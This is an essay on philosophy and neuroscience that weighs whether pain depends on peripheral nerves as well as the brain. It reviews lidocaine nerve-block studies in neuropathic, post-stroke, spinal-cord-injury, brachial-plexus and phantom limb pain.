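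They propose to use the difficulty as evidence. If researchers repeatedly fail to change a phenomenon without also changing something in a certain set of parts, the best explanation may be that the phenomenon consists in those parts. This doesn't help much with pain. If a drug acting only in the brain relieved a pain and left every nerve firing as before, that would show that the nerves are not the whole basis of the pain, but Aranyosi never claimed they were. The nerves could still be part of the basis, just as violins are part of an orchestra's sound even though the sound changes when only the flutes stop.

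Craver, with Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich, later revised the criterion so that a constituent is whatever lies on the causal route between a phenomenon's beginning and its end. If the phenomenon begins when a spark lands on a foot and ends with a shout, the nerve in the leg counts as a constituent. If it begins when the person starts to feel something, the impulses in the leg come too early to count, since those in C fibres set out about a second before the feeling starts. Applying the criterion to pain therefore requires knowing where a pain begins, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

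A more direct test would hold the brain fixed and vary the periphery. Let *B* stand for everything happening in the brain over some period, *P* for everything happening in the peripheral nerves, and *E* for the experience. The two positions are then:

Brain-centred account: *E* = *f*(*B*)

Peripheral mind hypothesis: *E* = *g*(*B*, *P*)

If experience depends only on the brain, the same brain activity always comes with the same experience. If it also depends on the peripheral nerves, the same brain activity could come with different experiences, depending on what those nerves are doing. To find out, an experimenter could silence a nerve and use implanted electrodes to keep the brain's activity exactly as it would have been with the nerve working. No existing device is nearly precise enough to do this.

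Better technology alone would not settle the dispute, as an example from colour vision shows. Some people may inherit two kinds of colour-blindness gene that together swap the pigments in their red-sensitive and green-sensitive cone cells. Martine Nida-Rümelin argued that if the rest of the visual system is unchanged, grass should cause the same brain activity in such a person as a tomato causes in others, and with it the sensation of red. Aranyosi, who counts the retina as peripheral for this purpose, replies that the pigment is part of the experience, so the person sees green like everyone else. Both expect the person to call grass green, because the person learned the word by looking at grass, so the person's reports could not decide between the two views.

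The same thing would happen in the ideal pain experiment, which silences a nerve while holding the brain's activity fixed. Speech, memory and facial expression all depend on the brain. If its activity stays the same, the volunteer will say the same words and later remember the same pain, whether or not the experience changed when the nerve fell silent. The volunteer could report a difference only if the brain's activity had changed, and then the experimenter would have failed to hold it fixed. So reports cannot settle the disputed claim, even in the one experiment that isolates it.

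Madary, following the philosophers Don Ross and James Ladyman, suggests giving up the distinction between causes and constituents, on the grounds that mature sciences such as physics and chemistry do without it. Researchers could instead ask whether the best scientific models of pain include the peripheral nerves. They could answer that question, but the answer would not show whether the nerves are constituents of pain or only causes of it, because a good model of pain after nerve injury would include the nerve in either case.

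### What each position predicts

Experiments can still bear on the dispute, because some possible results are compatible with only some of the positions. Pain that disappears when a nerve stops firing is compatible with all of them, but pain that continues while the whole periphery is silent or disconnected would count heavily against Aranyosi's position. The site of a nerve block also matters, because anaesthetic at the ankle stops impulses from the foot but does not stop the dorsal root ganglion from firing. Pain that persists after an ankle block may therefore still have a peripheral cause.

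In the table, "complete disconnection" means no afferent impulse from anywhere in the body reaches the spinal cord or brain. The entries for embodied and enactive accounts are inferences from their general claims, because their proponents have not committed to exact predictions.

| Position | Effective nerve block | Complete disconnection | Direct brain stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-centred account, including Melzack's neuromatrix | Pain stops if the nerve was driving it, and continues if brain activity sustains itself | Pain remains possible | The right pattern of activity is enough for pain |
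| Aranyosi's peripheral mind hypothesis | Pain stops if the block silences all the peripheral activity that belongs to it | No pain; a clear case of pain would refute the hypothesis | Pain is possible, because the device stands in for the nerve |
| Owesen's bodily theory | The pain stops if the block prevents nociceptors from causing the experience; any remaining experience is of a pain that does not exist | Experiences of pain are possible, but no pains | An experience of pain without a pain |
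| Embodied and enactive accounts | Pain changes, by an amount that depends on the rest of the body and the situation | Pain changes but may continue, since hormones and immune molecules still reach the brain through the blood | Pain is possible in a living person, and doubtful in an isolated brain |

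## Nerve blocks in pain after nerve damage, stroke and spinal cord injury

In a debate at a 2015 meeting on neuropathic pain in Nice, Tony Dickenson of University College London argued that chronic pain is a matter of the brain, and Jordi Serra of King's College Hospital argued that the peripheral nerves are critical. According to IASP's *Chronic pain is a brain thang*, which the two speakers largely wrote, both accepted that feeling pain requires a brain but disagreed about where the signals behind chronic pain come from.

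Dickenson pointed out that the severity of pain often bears little relation to the amount of peripheral damage, and that the spinal cord and brain can suppress or amplify incoming signals. He argued that in chronic pain the cord becomes hypersensitive and the descending pathways shift from inhibiting it to exciting it. He concluded that peripheral input is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the distressing experience that patients report.

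Serra agreed that the brain modulates pain, but he did not think that, after damage to a peripheral nerve, the central nervous system could become the only or even the main source of the impulses that the pain depends on. He argued that injured nociceptors become hyperexcitable and fire spontaneously, and he presented electrical recordings from patients in support. He bet that a treatment that stopped those impulses would be the perfect painkiller for peripheral neuropathic pain, and that treatments acting on the descending pathways would never match it.

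Serra's argument is consistent with the brain-centred account. He even said that, as far as anyone knows, conscious experience takes place in the central nervous system. If he is right, the damaged nerve drives the pain, but whether it is also a constituent of the pain remains open. Doctors can test his hypothesis, at least for an hour or two, by blocking the nerve with a local anaesthetic.

### What numbing a nerve can show

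Lidocaine, the anaesthetic in most of these studies, blocks the sodium channels that nerve fibres need to carry impulses. If a pain has become self-sustaining in the spinal cord or brain, injecting lidocaine around the nerve should numb the limb without stopping the pain. If the pain stops, it depended on impulses passing through that nerve. The American Pain Society's *PAIN Summary* (2018) sets out this reasoning for pain after a stroke.

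A toy model makes the reasoning and its limits easier to see. Suppose that pain-related activity in the brain has two parts. One is input from the limb (*I*) multiplied by gain (*g*), which is how strongly the central nervous system responds to that input. The other is activity that central neurons generate on their own (*S*). The person feels pain only if the total exceeds a threshold (*T*):

pain = (*g* × *I*) + *S* − *T*, or zero if the result is negative

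A complete nerve block sets *I* to zero. The table applies the formula to five imaginary people, with *T* set at 4.

| Person | *I* | *g* | *S* | Pain before block | Pain during block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Injured nerve that fires too much | 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary input, over-responsive brain | 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Raised input, raised gain and some central firing | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
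| Mostly self-sustaining central firing | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Three of the four people in pain get complete relief, although only one of them has a purely peripheral abnormality. So relief shows only that, without input from the nerve, central neurons are not active enough to cause pain. Those neurons may still be somewhat active, and the nerve may be firing normally.

A failed block is also ambiguous, because the anaesthetic may have missed part of the nerve, or the impulses may start above the injection, for example in the dorsal root ganglion.

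### Pain from damaged nerves

Serra's bet was about peripheral neuropathic pain, and Simon Haroutounian and colleagues had published a direct test of it the year before, in 14 patients with chronic foot pain. Seven had injured a nerve on one side, and seven had pain in both feet from polyneuropathy, a disease of many nerves that usually begins in the feet. Each patient had an ultrasound-guided lidocaine block of the nerves to one foot and, in a separate session, an infusion of lidocaine into a vein, in random order.

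The block abolished the pain on the treated side in all 14 patients, including some whose sensory tests beforehand had shown signs of central sensitisation. The median time to relief was ten minutes. A block near the foot does not stop the dorsal root ganglion from firing, so firing there was apparently not enough to sustain the pain.

Some of the lidocaine around a nerve leaks into the blood and reaches the spinal cord and brain, where it might relieve pain directly. The infusion tested whether this could explain the relief from the block. Srinivasa Raja and Matthias Ringkamp, in IASP's *A Sore Spot*, report that the infusion produced a concentration in the blood 8.5 times as high as the block did, yet reduced spontaneous pain by only 45.5% on average, with wide variation between patients. If relief rises in proportion to concentration, the lidocaine that leaked from the block would have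 reduced the pain by about 5% (45.5 ÷ 8.5), and nearly all of the relief would have come from the block's effect on the nerve.

Even the 45.5% may overstate the effect of lidocaine in the blood, because Haroutounian's study had no placebo. *Intravenous lidocaine in the management of chronic peripheral neuropathic pain* describes a double-blind trial in 34 patients, most of whom had diabetic nerve pain or pain after shingles. The trial found no significant difference between lidocaine infusions and diphenhydramine, a sedating antihistamine. Its main outcome was pain four weeks later, so it is weak evidence about the first half-hour. But if a placebo response explains part of the improvement during Haroutounian's infusions, it could also explain part of the improvement during the blocks.

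Raja and Ringkamp thought this unlikely to explain the main result, since every patient had total relief within minutes. They concluded that no independent central generator had developed in these patients, despite how long they had been in pain, and that central changes alone may be insufficient to produce chronic pain. The first conclusion is well supported for spontaneous pain. The study provides much less evidence about allodynia, as they also noted, because nobody can test whether a light touch hurts when the foot cannot feel it.

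Some animal evidence points the other way. In *Transient peripheral compression induces persistent central pain*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tied three loose ligatures around the sciatic nerve in the hind leg of mice and removed them after two hours. The nerve recovered its structure and the mice walked normally again, but for the remaining 250 days of the experiment they pulled the paw on that side away from lighter pressure and milder heat than healthy mice did. The opposite paw later became sensitive too, which is hard to explain by a change confined to the injured nerve. Luo and colleagues infer that the brief injury set off central sensitisation, which then maintained itself.

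That inference goes further than the experiment supports. The researchers gave no drug after surgery and never blocked the nerve, so they did not test whether the sensitivity needed continuing input. Their evidence of recovery came from stained sections of the nerve, cortical responses to electrical stimulation of the nerve, and the animals' footprints. A nerve could pass all of these tests even if a minority of its C fibres remained hyperexcitable. Signals from pressure and heat on the paw reach the brain through the nerve, so the results are stronger evidence of a high *g* in the toy model than of a high *S*.

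### Pain after a stroke

If central neurons can generate pain by themselves, this is most likely to be seen in people whose original injury was in the brain. Central post-stroke pain is neuropathic pain that follows a stroke in the brain's sensory pathways. It affects up to 12% of stroke survivors, according to Barbosa, da Silva and colleagues (2022) in *Dissecting central post-stroke pain*. Ford, Tambou and colleagues report in *Photothrombotic Ischemic Thalamic Stroke in Mice Recapitulates Spontaneous Pain Features* that it affects about half of people whose stroke hits the thalamus. The pain can be burning, aching or like an electric shock. It usually affects the side of the body opposite the stroke, sometimes only part of an arm or leg, and responds poorly to drugs that help with other neuropathic pain.

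The traditional explanation of pain after a stroke is that the stroke removes inhibition from neurons in the thalamus, which then fire on their own. On this view, the limb where the patient feels the pain is healthy and doesn't contribute to it, so numbing the limb should not relieve the pain.

In *How central is central poststroke pain?*, Haroutounian, Ford and colleagues (2018) injected lidocaine around the nerves to a painful arm or leg in eight patients with central poststroke pain, using ultrasound to check that it had spread around the nerves. Thirty minutes later, seven patients had no pain, and the eighth had more than 50% relief. The median pain score fell from 6.5 out of 10 to 0. The block also eliminated the patients' hypersensitivity to touch and temperature, as expected in a numb limb. According to the American Pain Society summary, the eighth patient was also free of pain at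 some point during the half-hour.

The reported P value of 0.008 is about as low as a sample of eight patients allows. If the block had no effect and each patient's score was equally likely to rise or fall, the probability that all eight would move in the same direction is 2 × (½)⁸, or 0.0078. Random fluctuation is therefore a poor explanation. A placebo response remains possible because the study was open-label, so patients and researchers knew that the syringe contained lidocaine.

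If the relief was real, the pain depended on signals from a healthy leg, even though it began with a stroke. Haroutounian and colleagues propose that sensitised neurons in the brain respond abnormally to these signals. Even a resting limb constantly sends impulses about the warmth of the skin, the pressure of clothing or the position of a joint. In their account, these impulses were too weak to activate the neurons involved in pain before the stroke, but are strong enough to do so afterwards. This corresponds to the third person in the table, whose input is normal but whose gain is nine times too high.

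The American Pain Society summary mentions another possibility, that damage to the central nervous system makes the peripheral afferents themselves hyperexcitable, as seems to have happened in some animal experiments. In that case, the stroke would also have made the signals from the limb abnormal. A nerve block would relieve the pain under either explanation, but recordings from single fibres in these patients could distinguish the two, because the fibres would fire abnormally only under the second.

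The difference matters for Aranyosi's hypothesis. If the ordinary-input explanation is right, and a patient's two legs send much the same impulses although only one hurts, then the difference between hurting and not hurting lies entirely in the brain. Aranyosi could still say that the impulses from the painful leg are part of the pain. But he could not point to anything about them that makes them suited to be part of a pain, because the other leg sends much the same impulses and doesn't hurt. The brain-centred account gives a simpler description, in which ordinary impulses cause pain by acting on an abnormal brain.

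A mouse experiment seems at first to contradict the human results. *Functional characterization of a mouse model for central post-stroke pain* (2016) describes mice that became hypersensitive after damage to one side of the thalamus, in the nucleus where strokes typically cause this kind of pain in humans. Drugs that inhibited key parts of the pain system in the periphery and spinal cord neither prevented the hypersensitivity nor reduced it once it had developed. Lidocaine injected into the damaged part of the thalamus completely reversed it.

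These drugs were not a nerve block and did not silence all input from the limb. The researchers also measured only evoked hypersensitivity, an animal's reaction when someone touches or heats its paw, which depends on input from the paw. The experiment shows that overactivity in the thalamus was maintaining the exaggerated response to that input, as the ordinary-input explanation predicts. It counts more heavily against the idea that hyperexcitable afferents are to blame, since drugs acting on the periphery might then have helped. Ford and colleagues have since produced mice with thalamic strokes that also show signs of spontaneous pain. Blocking the nerves to the affected limb in those mice would match the human study much more closely.

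A case from Shanghai raises a different doubt, about whether a block relieves post-stroke pain only by cutting off sensation. *Thalamic pain alleviated by stellate ganglion block* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a 66-year-old woman who had had stabbing pain in her right hand and the right side of her face for three years after a stroke. She was given an injection of anaesthetic at the stellate ganglion, a cluster in the neck that belongs to the sympathetic nervous system, which regulates blood vessels and sweating. The pain eased. A stellate block does not normally numb the hand, so relief apparently did not require stopping the hand's ordinary sensory input. Perhaps sympathetic nerves were contributing to that input, or perhaps she responded to the procedure itself. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

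### Pain below a spinal cord injury

After a stroke, signals from the limb can still reach the brain. A complete break in the spinal cord stops signals from the legs, yet some people with such a break feel pain in their legs. This led Melzack to look beyond the cord for the source of the pain, and Elpidorou raised it as an objection to Aranyosi.

*Central pain in spinal cord injury* (Finnerup, 2009) describes a postal survey in which about 70% of people with spinal cord injuries had chronic pain, and between 30% and 50% had central neuropathic pain. Damage to the spinothalamic tract, the main pain pathway to the brain, was equally common in injured people with and without pain. Those with pain had larger lesions in the grey matter at the centre of the cord.

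Finnerup therefore suggests that a group of hyperexcitable cells at the upper edge of the injury acts as a "spinal pain generator". Signals from these cells travel up through chains of neurons to parts of the brain that used to receive input from the legs. Activity there still feels as if it comes from the legs, so a person with an injury at waist height feels burning in their feet. In this hypothesis the pain starts in the spinal cord, outside both the brain and the peripheral nervous system, so a leg nerve block could not reach its source.

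In 1991, Paul Loubser and William Donovan tried to reach such a source with spinal anaesthesia in a double-blind trial. SCIRE Project's *Anaesthetic Medications* reports that 21 patients with pain after spinal cord injury each had two injections into the fluid around the lower spine, one of 5% lidocaine and one of placebo. After lidocaine, 13 patients improved and the other eight felt no change. The average reduction in pain was statistically significant and lasted about two hours. Loubser and Donovan thought the injection was more useful for diagnosis than for treatment.

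The results are harder to interpret, because lidocaine in the spinal fluid blocks the nerve roots it reaches but can also act on the cord. If an injury is truly complete, blocking the roots below it should not matter, because their impulses could not have reached the brain. Relief in such a patient would suggest that the drug had risen to the upper edge of the injury and suppressed the cells there, or the roots entering beside them. If some fibres had survived the injury, relief could instead mean that ordinary input from the legs had been driving the pain. In the eight patients who did not improve, the drug may not have reached the source, or the source may have been in the brain. The placebo makes this study better controlled than the studies of limb blocks, but the study locates the source of the pain much less precisely.

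Even the eight patients who did not improve had input from peripheral nerves. A person with a complete break at waist height still has working nerves in the arms, chest and face. Nerves that enter the cord just above the break keep exciting the cells at the upper edge of the injury, including any that have become hyperexcitable. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut straight to the brainstem, bypassing the cord. So pain below a complete injury shows that a person can feel pain in the feet with no neural input from the feet, but not that a brain can produce pain with no peripheral input at all, which is the case Aranyosi said would refute him.

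*Impact of Peripheral Afferent Input on Central Neuropathic Pain* describes a trial at Aarhus University in Denmark meant to test whether ordinary input also drives pain after spinal cord injury. The plan was to give 20 patients a lidocaine block on one occasion and a saline injection on another, without telling them or the researchers which was which. The hypothesis, as for stroke, is that the painful region sends normal signals and a change in central gain makes them hurt. Patients with leg pain are eligible only if their injury is incomplete, and all patients must have some feeling left in the painful area. These criteria make sense because a block can only remove input that was getting through, but they mean the results would not apply to people whose legs hurt after a complete injury.

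The trial does not appear to have reported results. One registry copy still lists it as not yet enrolling, while the trial tracker Syfrah (2022) gives a start date of December 2022 and shows that its expected completion date has passed and its status is unknown. A Swiss, German and British group has funding to look for the hyperexcitable afferents directly. ERA-NET NEURON's *The peripheral nervous system as a driver of neuropathic pain* describes plans to follow 30 people for six months after a spinal cord injury, take skin biopsies and test how easily their nociceptors fire.

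### Pain after nerve roots tear from the cord

Pain after injury to the brachial plexus, the network of nerves that runs from the neck into the arm, is harder to attribute to the peripheral nerves. A violent pull on the arm, as in a motorcycle crash, can tear the nerve roots out of the spinal cord. In this injury, called avulsion, the roots tear between the dorsal root ganglion and the cord (Teixeira, da Paz and colleagues, 2015, *Neuropathic pain after brachial plexus avulsion*). The cell bodies in the ganglion survive and remain connected to the arm, but their signals cannot reach the cord through the torn root.

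Despite this, most people with brachial plexus injuries have pain, and some studies have found neuropathic pain in up to 95% of them. The pain is also worse when more roots have torn. *Pain phenomena and sensory recovery following brachial plexus avulsion injury* reports a statistically significant correlation between pain and the number of torn roots in 76 patients. If input from the arm were causing the pain, people who lost more of that input should have less pain.

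The most likely source of the pain is the dorsal horn. Avulsion damages the cord as well as the roots, and it removes some of the inhibition that normally restrains dorsal horn neurons. In cats, neurons in one of the deeper layers of the dorsal horn began to fire regularly and at high frequency about three weeks after avulsion. Recordings from patients show more of this overactivity after avulsion than after other peripheral nerve injuries. Surgeons can destroy the strip of cord where the torn roots used to enter, and this often relieves the pain significantly. Unlike a nerve block, this surgery leaves the nerves alone and destroys the central neurons that seem to be generating the pain.

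Aranyosi's decisive test is to sever every afferent where it joins the cord, and avulsion comes close to doing this for the nerves of one arm. People can clearly still feel pain in the arm afterwards. The torn-off ganglia may go on firing, but it would be strange to count that firing as part of a pain it cannot influence. As with cord injury, a defender of Aranyosi's view has to appeal to the nerves that remain.

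Neighbouring nerves that are still intact do seem to contribute to the pain. Teixeira and colleagues report that dorsal horn neurons that have lost their own input begin to respond to these nerves, and that some patients have trigger zones in skin with a normal nerve supply. In the study of 76 patients, touch or temperature caused pain at the border between affected and unaffected skin in 18% of those examined within six months and 37% of those examined later. So some of the input that the toy model calls *I* may come from the shoulder or chest instead of the arm.

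This might explain a puzzling case in *Cervical selective nerve root injection alleviates chronic refractory pain* (Chikama, Maeda and colleagues, 2022). A 40-year-old man had torn his left brachial plexus in a motorcycle accident. An injection at a nerve root in his neck relieved his pain, although a torn root delivers no impulses for the drug to block. The drug may have reached a neighbouring root that was still intact, or the spinal cord itself. He had also had surgery to transfer nerves from between his ribs, which makes the result harder to interpret, and the relief could also have been a placebo response.

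Input from the limb may also reduce pain, contrary to the toy model's assumption that it can only add to it. In the 76 patients, surgical repair of the plexus was associated with less pain. The patients were not randomised, so those who had repairs may have differed in other ways. But if the effect is real, restoring a nerve supply to the arm helped reduce the activity of the overactive neurons. Normal activity in the peripheral nerves would then suppress pain, much as touch fibres do in the gate control theory, and losing that activity would contribute to the pain.

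### Expectation, numbness and small samples

The evidence from limb blocks is limited because it comes from only 22 patients, 14 with nerve damage and eight with stroke, and neither study had a placebo group.

Expectation can relieve pain substantially, as Dickenson noted in the debate, and a procedure as impressive as an ultrasound-guided injection could raise expectations. But placebo responses vary widely between people and are usually partial, so it would be surprising if expectation alone gave complete relief to all 14 patients, and then to all eight in a group whose pain is notoriously hard to treat.

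Adding a saline injection only partly solves the problem, because a real block makes the limb numb and often weak within minutes, and saline does not. Most patients, and anyone who examines them, will work out which injection they had, so the trial will not be double-blind in practice. A better control might be to numb a painless part of the same limb, so that both procedures cause numbness but only one stops input from the painful area. An intravenous infusion, as in the 2014 study, controls for the drug but does not numb the foot.

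Losing all feeling in a foot might also make people more likely to say that it does not hurt, but it does not force them to report that the pain has gone. People with torn nerve roots have an arm that is both numb and extremely painful, and they have no difficulty saying so.

The samples are too small to show precisely how many patients have pain of this kind. Suppose a quarter of people with post-stroke pain have pain that no limb block could relieve. A random sample of eight would still include none of them about 10% of the time (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). For the 14 patients with nerve damage, the same assumption gives a chance of about 2% (0.75¹⁴ ≈ 0.018). The stroke study is therefore good evidence that some post-stroke pain depends on the limb, but weak evidence that nearly all of it does. It also included only people whose pain was in an arm or leg that a block could cover, and people with pain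 across half the body may be different.

A French trial should improve the evidence on stroke. Inserm's *The Role of Peripheral Afferents in Modulating Post-stroke Central Pain* describes a plan to randomise 36 patients to lidocaine, levobupivacaine (a longer-acting anaesthetic) or saline, with two blocks 14 days apart. The investigators calculated that ten patients per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect, and added two per group for dropouts. The trial began in February 2024 and was still recruiting in April 2026. It was due to finish on 8 September 2026, and no results have appeared.

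The 2014 result may also get a blinded test. In the University of Aarhus trial *Peripheral Nerve Block in Patients With Painful Diabetic Polyneuropathy*, researchers planned to give 16 patients both a lidocaine block and a saline injection, in random order. They expected such a large effect that they let patients keep taking their usual painkillers. The trial's registry entry lists a completion date of 31 December 2026 but was last updated in January 2021.

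## Phantom limb pain

Up to 98% of amputees have phantom sensations, such as warmth, tingling or a sense of where the missing fingers are, and 50% to 80% have phantom pain, which seems to come from the missing part, according to estimates cited in *Exploring phantom phenomena following brachial plexus block in intact limbs* (Pettersen, Valle and colleagues, 2025). Many also have residual limb pain, or pain in the stump.

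According to *Altered bodily perceptions in chronic neuropathic pain conditions*, people with phantom limbs can often feel pain in one specific part of a missing finger. In 25% to 30% of cases the phantom shortens, so that the hand seems to grow out of the stump or lie inside it. Researchers call this telescoping.

Melzack based his case for the brain on phantom limbs, since a missing foot cannot send signals. Aranyosi replied that an amputee's nerves still work above the cut, but this supports his view only if those nerves contribute to the phantom. Doctors first looked for such a contribution in the stump, where cut nerves often form neuromas, tangles of sprouting fibres that can fire without a stimulus. Tapping a neuroma can send a shock through the phantom, but numbing the neuromas, or the nerves above them, often failed to stop the pain. Most researchers then turned to the brain for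 an explanation, according to *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain* (Vaso, Adahan and colleagues, 2014).

### The cortical reorganisation theory

The primary somatosensory cortex contains a map of the body in which the hand area lies next to the face area. In monkeys that had lost sensory input from an arm, the arm's area began to respond to touch on the face. *Phantom-limb pain as a perceptual correlate of cortical reorganization following arm amputation* (Flor, Elbert and colleagues, 1995) examines whether a similar change in people is related to phantom pain.

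The researchers interviewed 65 arm amputees by telephone and chose 13 whose phantom pain ranged from none to severe. An air-driven device lightly touched each side of the lower lip (or the chin, in the first five people) and two fingers of the remaining hand, 1,000 times at each site, while sensors recorded the brain's magnetic field. The researchers used these recordings to calculate where in the cortex each response was centred. They could not touch the missing hand, so they estimated the position of its cortical area by reflecting that of the remaining hand across the midline of the brain. They measured reorganisation by how far the face response had shifted, relative to the hand area, on the side of the brain that had served the missing arm.

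The average shift was 2.05 cm in the eight people with phantom pain and 0.43 cm in the five without. Across all 13, the correlation between shift and pain was 0.93. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide (about 0.78 to 0.98 by the usual formula), but even the lower bound is high for a study of pain. The shift was not related to painless phantom sensations, telescoping or stump pain.

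Flor and colleagues suggested that the reorganisation might cause phantom pain. They thought this was consistent with both Melzack's neuromatrix and evidence that the peripheral nerves contribute. Vaso and colleagues point out that the correlation between pain and reorganisation could be explained equally well by abnormal firing in the cut nerves causing both. They add that electrically stimulating the primary somatosensory cortex does not normally hurt, so it is unclear why signals from the face should become painful by reaching the hand area.

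Mirror therapy grew out of similar ideas. An amputee positions a mirror so that the intact limb's reflection appears where the missing limb would be, then watches the reflection while moving the intact limb. Seeing the phantom "move" is meant to resolve a conflict between what the brain expects from the limb and what it receives, and perhaps to restore the map. Most patients in small studies have reported some relief. The first randomised trial with a sham treatment studied people who had lost part of a leg, and the mirror reduced their pain more than a covered mirror or imagined movements did. Trials of this kind remain small, patients can see whether their mirror is covered, and nobody has established how the treatment works. If the relief is real, vision can modulate phantom pain. But it could do so even if firing in the peripheral nerves caused the pain, so mirror therapy is not good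 evidence that the pain starts in the cortex.

### Injections beside the spine

Anaesthetic in a stump does not stop the dorsal root ganglia from firing, and in animals these ganglia often fire more vigorously after nerve injury than neuromas do. Vaso and colleagues therefore injected lidocaine at or near the spine in 31 people with phantom pain who had lost all or part of a leg or foot. Sixteen were patients in Tirana, Albania, where land mines had caused many of the amputations, and 15 were at Tel Hashomer in Israel.

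Eleven of the Tirana patients had a spinal block, an injection into the fluid around the nerve roots in the lower back. Their phantom pain had averaged 7.1 out of 10. It disappeared in all 11, usually within five to ten minutes, and began to return two to three hours later, as they regained movement in their legs. Painless phantom sensations also disappeared in everyone except one woman. Her stump still hurt when the doctors tapped it, which suggests that her block was incomplete.

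A spinal block cuts off both legs at once, so it cannot show where the impulses start. In 13 of the Tirana patients, including eight who had already had a spinal block, Vaso and colleagues used a CT scanner to guide a needle into the gap between two vertebrae where a single ganglion lies. Lidocaine injected there ended the phantom pain in 11 patients and reduced it by an estimated 60% and 90% in the other two. One ganglion was usually enough, although at least three supply the leg. The researchers suggest that pain occurs only when the total firing from several ganglia exceeds a threshold, as in the toy model used earlier for nerve blocks. Silencing one ganglion could then bring the total below the threshold. They also could not rule out that lidocaine had spread to a neighbouring ganglion.

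To test for the effects of expectation, the researchers varied what they told patients independently of what they injected. Sometimes they promised relief and injected nothing. Every patient had at least two injections that could not block a nerve, one of saline and one of the contrast fluid that shows up on a scan. The researchers usually injected the lidocaine without telling patients when they were doing so or what it was. They also warmed the fluids to body temperature, because early patients had felt the cold in their backs. Patients almost never reported a change after the sham, saline or contrast injections. One woman said saline had reduced her painless phantom sensations by 80%, but her pain disappeared only after lidocaine.

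A 57-year-old man from Kosovo had lost his right foot to a land mine 11 years earlier. His phantom big toe felt tightly bound, with pain he rated 5 to 6 out of 10. His other phantom toes were painless and he could move them. A sham injection, saline and contrast at the ganglion labelled L5 had no effect. Doctors then injected lidocaine there without telling him. Within two minutes he volunteered that most of the painful tightness had gone, and over the next few minutes he stopped feeling the toe at all. He still felt the other four toes until the doctors injected L4, the next ganglion up.

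The most informative patient was a man who had lost both legs. Lidocaine injected at the right L5 ganglion ended the pain in his right phantom leg but had no effect on his left. A week later, an injection on the left did the reverse. If the drug had acted through the blood or on the spinal cord, both legs should have improved each time. However, the man could probably tell which side was being injected, so his case is stronger evidence against a general effect of lidocaine than against an effect of expectation.

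### Why a weak solution points to the ganglion

Concentrated lidocaine at a ganglion would stop impulses that start there, but it would also stop impulses from a neuroma on their way to the cord. The treatment at Tel Hashomer helps to distinguish these two sources. Blocking an impulse that is travelling along a nerve takes a high concentration, typically around 100 millimolar, which is roughly a 2% solution. Preventing a ganglion cell from starting an impulse takes only about 10 micromolar, or one ten-thousandth as much. A weak enough solution should therefore stop the ganglion from starting impulses while letting those from the stump through.

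The Tel Hashomer doctors injected 0.3% lidocaine, usually at two ganglia. Ten of the 15 patients reported complete relief, four reported 75% to 95% and one reported 50%. Their stumps did not go numb, and they could walk on their artificial legs moments later, so signals from the stump must still have been reaching the spinal cord. Vaso and colleagues concluded that the ganglion, not the neuroma, is the main source of spontaneous phantom pain.

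The 0.3% lidocaine may have blocked some impulses passing through the ganglion as well as silencing its cells. Scaling from the 2% solution puts it at about 15 millimolar, some 1,500 times the concentration that is enough to silence a ganglion cell. Patients could still feel their stumps and walk, which is evidence that impulses got past the drug, but these abilities depend largely on thick fibres. Thin pain fibres may have been more vulnerable, much as a low-dose epidural in labour can relieve pain while leaving a woman able to move her legs. The Tel Hashomer injections also combined lidocaine, contrast fluid and a steroid in one syringe, so there was no separate saline stage for comparison.

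Vaso and colleagues acknowledge that their study as a whole was not a randomised, blinded, placebo-controlled trial. No group received only placebo injections, the staff knew what they were injecting, and nobody followed the patients systematically afterwards. However, the researchers left a catheter beside the ganglion in three patients and repeated the lidocaine every few hours. Those patients had no phantom pain for 5, 10 and 12 days, a long time for a placebo response to remain complete.

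The study supports Serra's side of the debate with Dickenson. Like Serra, Vaso and colleagues treat the peripheral nervous system as a driver of the pain and locate conscious perception in the central nervous system.

### Blocks further down the limb

If the ganglion is the main source, anaesthetic further down the limb should often fail. Vaso and colleagues blocked the femoral nerve in one patient and the sciatic nerve in another, and neither patient's phantom pain changed, although injections at the spine had relieved both. The femoral block is weak evidence, because most of the foot's nerve supply runs through the sciatic nerve. Numbing the neuromas in two patients, one of whom had also had a nerve block, stopped the shocks caused by tapping them but had no marked effect on the phantom.

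In *Effects of Regional Anesthesia on Phantom Limb Pain* (1997), Lutzenberger, Birbaumer and colleagues blocked the brachial plexus in six arm amputees with phantom pain and four without. In three of the six, the pain virtually disappeared and so did the shift in the cortical map, a change of about 2 cm. In the other three, neither the pain nor the map changed much. A shift that can vanish during a nerve block is unlikely to consist of newly grown connections, and in the three people whose pain was relieved, it seems to have depended on continuing input from the arm.

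Flor and the other researchers saw the result as a sign that reorganisation and pain might be causally related. *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* sets out four possible explanations. Losing the input may have restored the map, which ended the pain, or it may have ended the pain, which restored the map. The input may also have been maintaining the pain and the altered map separately, or the two may be one process that researchers observe in two ways. On any of these explanations, the cortex was not sustaining the pain on its own in the three people who improved. In the three who did not, the source could have been in the brain or in the ganglia, which lie above a plexus block and were not injected later.

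Nina Stockfleth Buch compared lidocaine with placebo, which these studies had not done. In Buch's double-blind crossover trial, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Postamputation Pain*, 12 amputees had a lidocaine block and a saline injection in random order. According to Syfrah, they rated their pain for two hours after each. Aarhus University's *Peripheral mechanisms in postamputation pain* (2019), a summary of Buch's doctoral thesis, reports that lidocaine reduced phantom pain compared with saline. Another study in the thesis found that neuromas were no more common in amputees with pain than in those without. A neuroma alone is therefore not enough to cause phantom pain, although some neuromas may fire more than others.

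A much larger trial tested whether a longer block gave lasting relief. Ilfeld, Khatibi and colleagues (2021), in *Ambulatory continuous peripheral nerve blocks to treat postamputation phantom limb pain*, enrolled 144 people at four American medical centres. Each went home with a portable pump that delivered either the anaesthetic ropivacaine or saline to the nerves of the amputated limb for six days. Four weeks after treatment began, average phantom pain was 3.0 out of 10 in the ropivacaine group and 4.5 in the saline group. After adjustment for differences at the start, the gap was 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.2). The investigators designed the trial to detect a difference of 1.7 points, about the improvement individual patients usually consider worthwhile.

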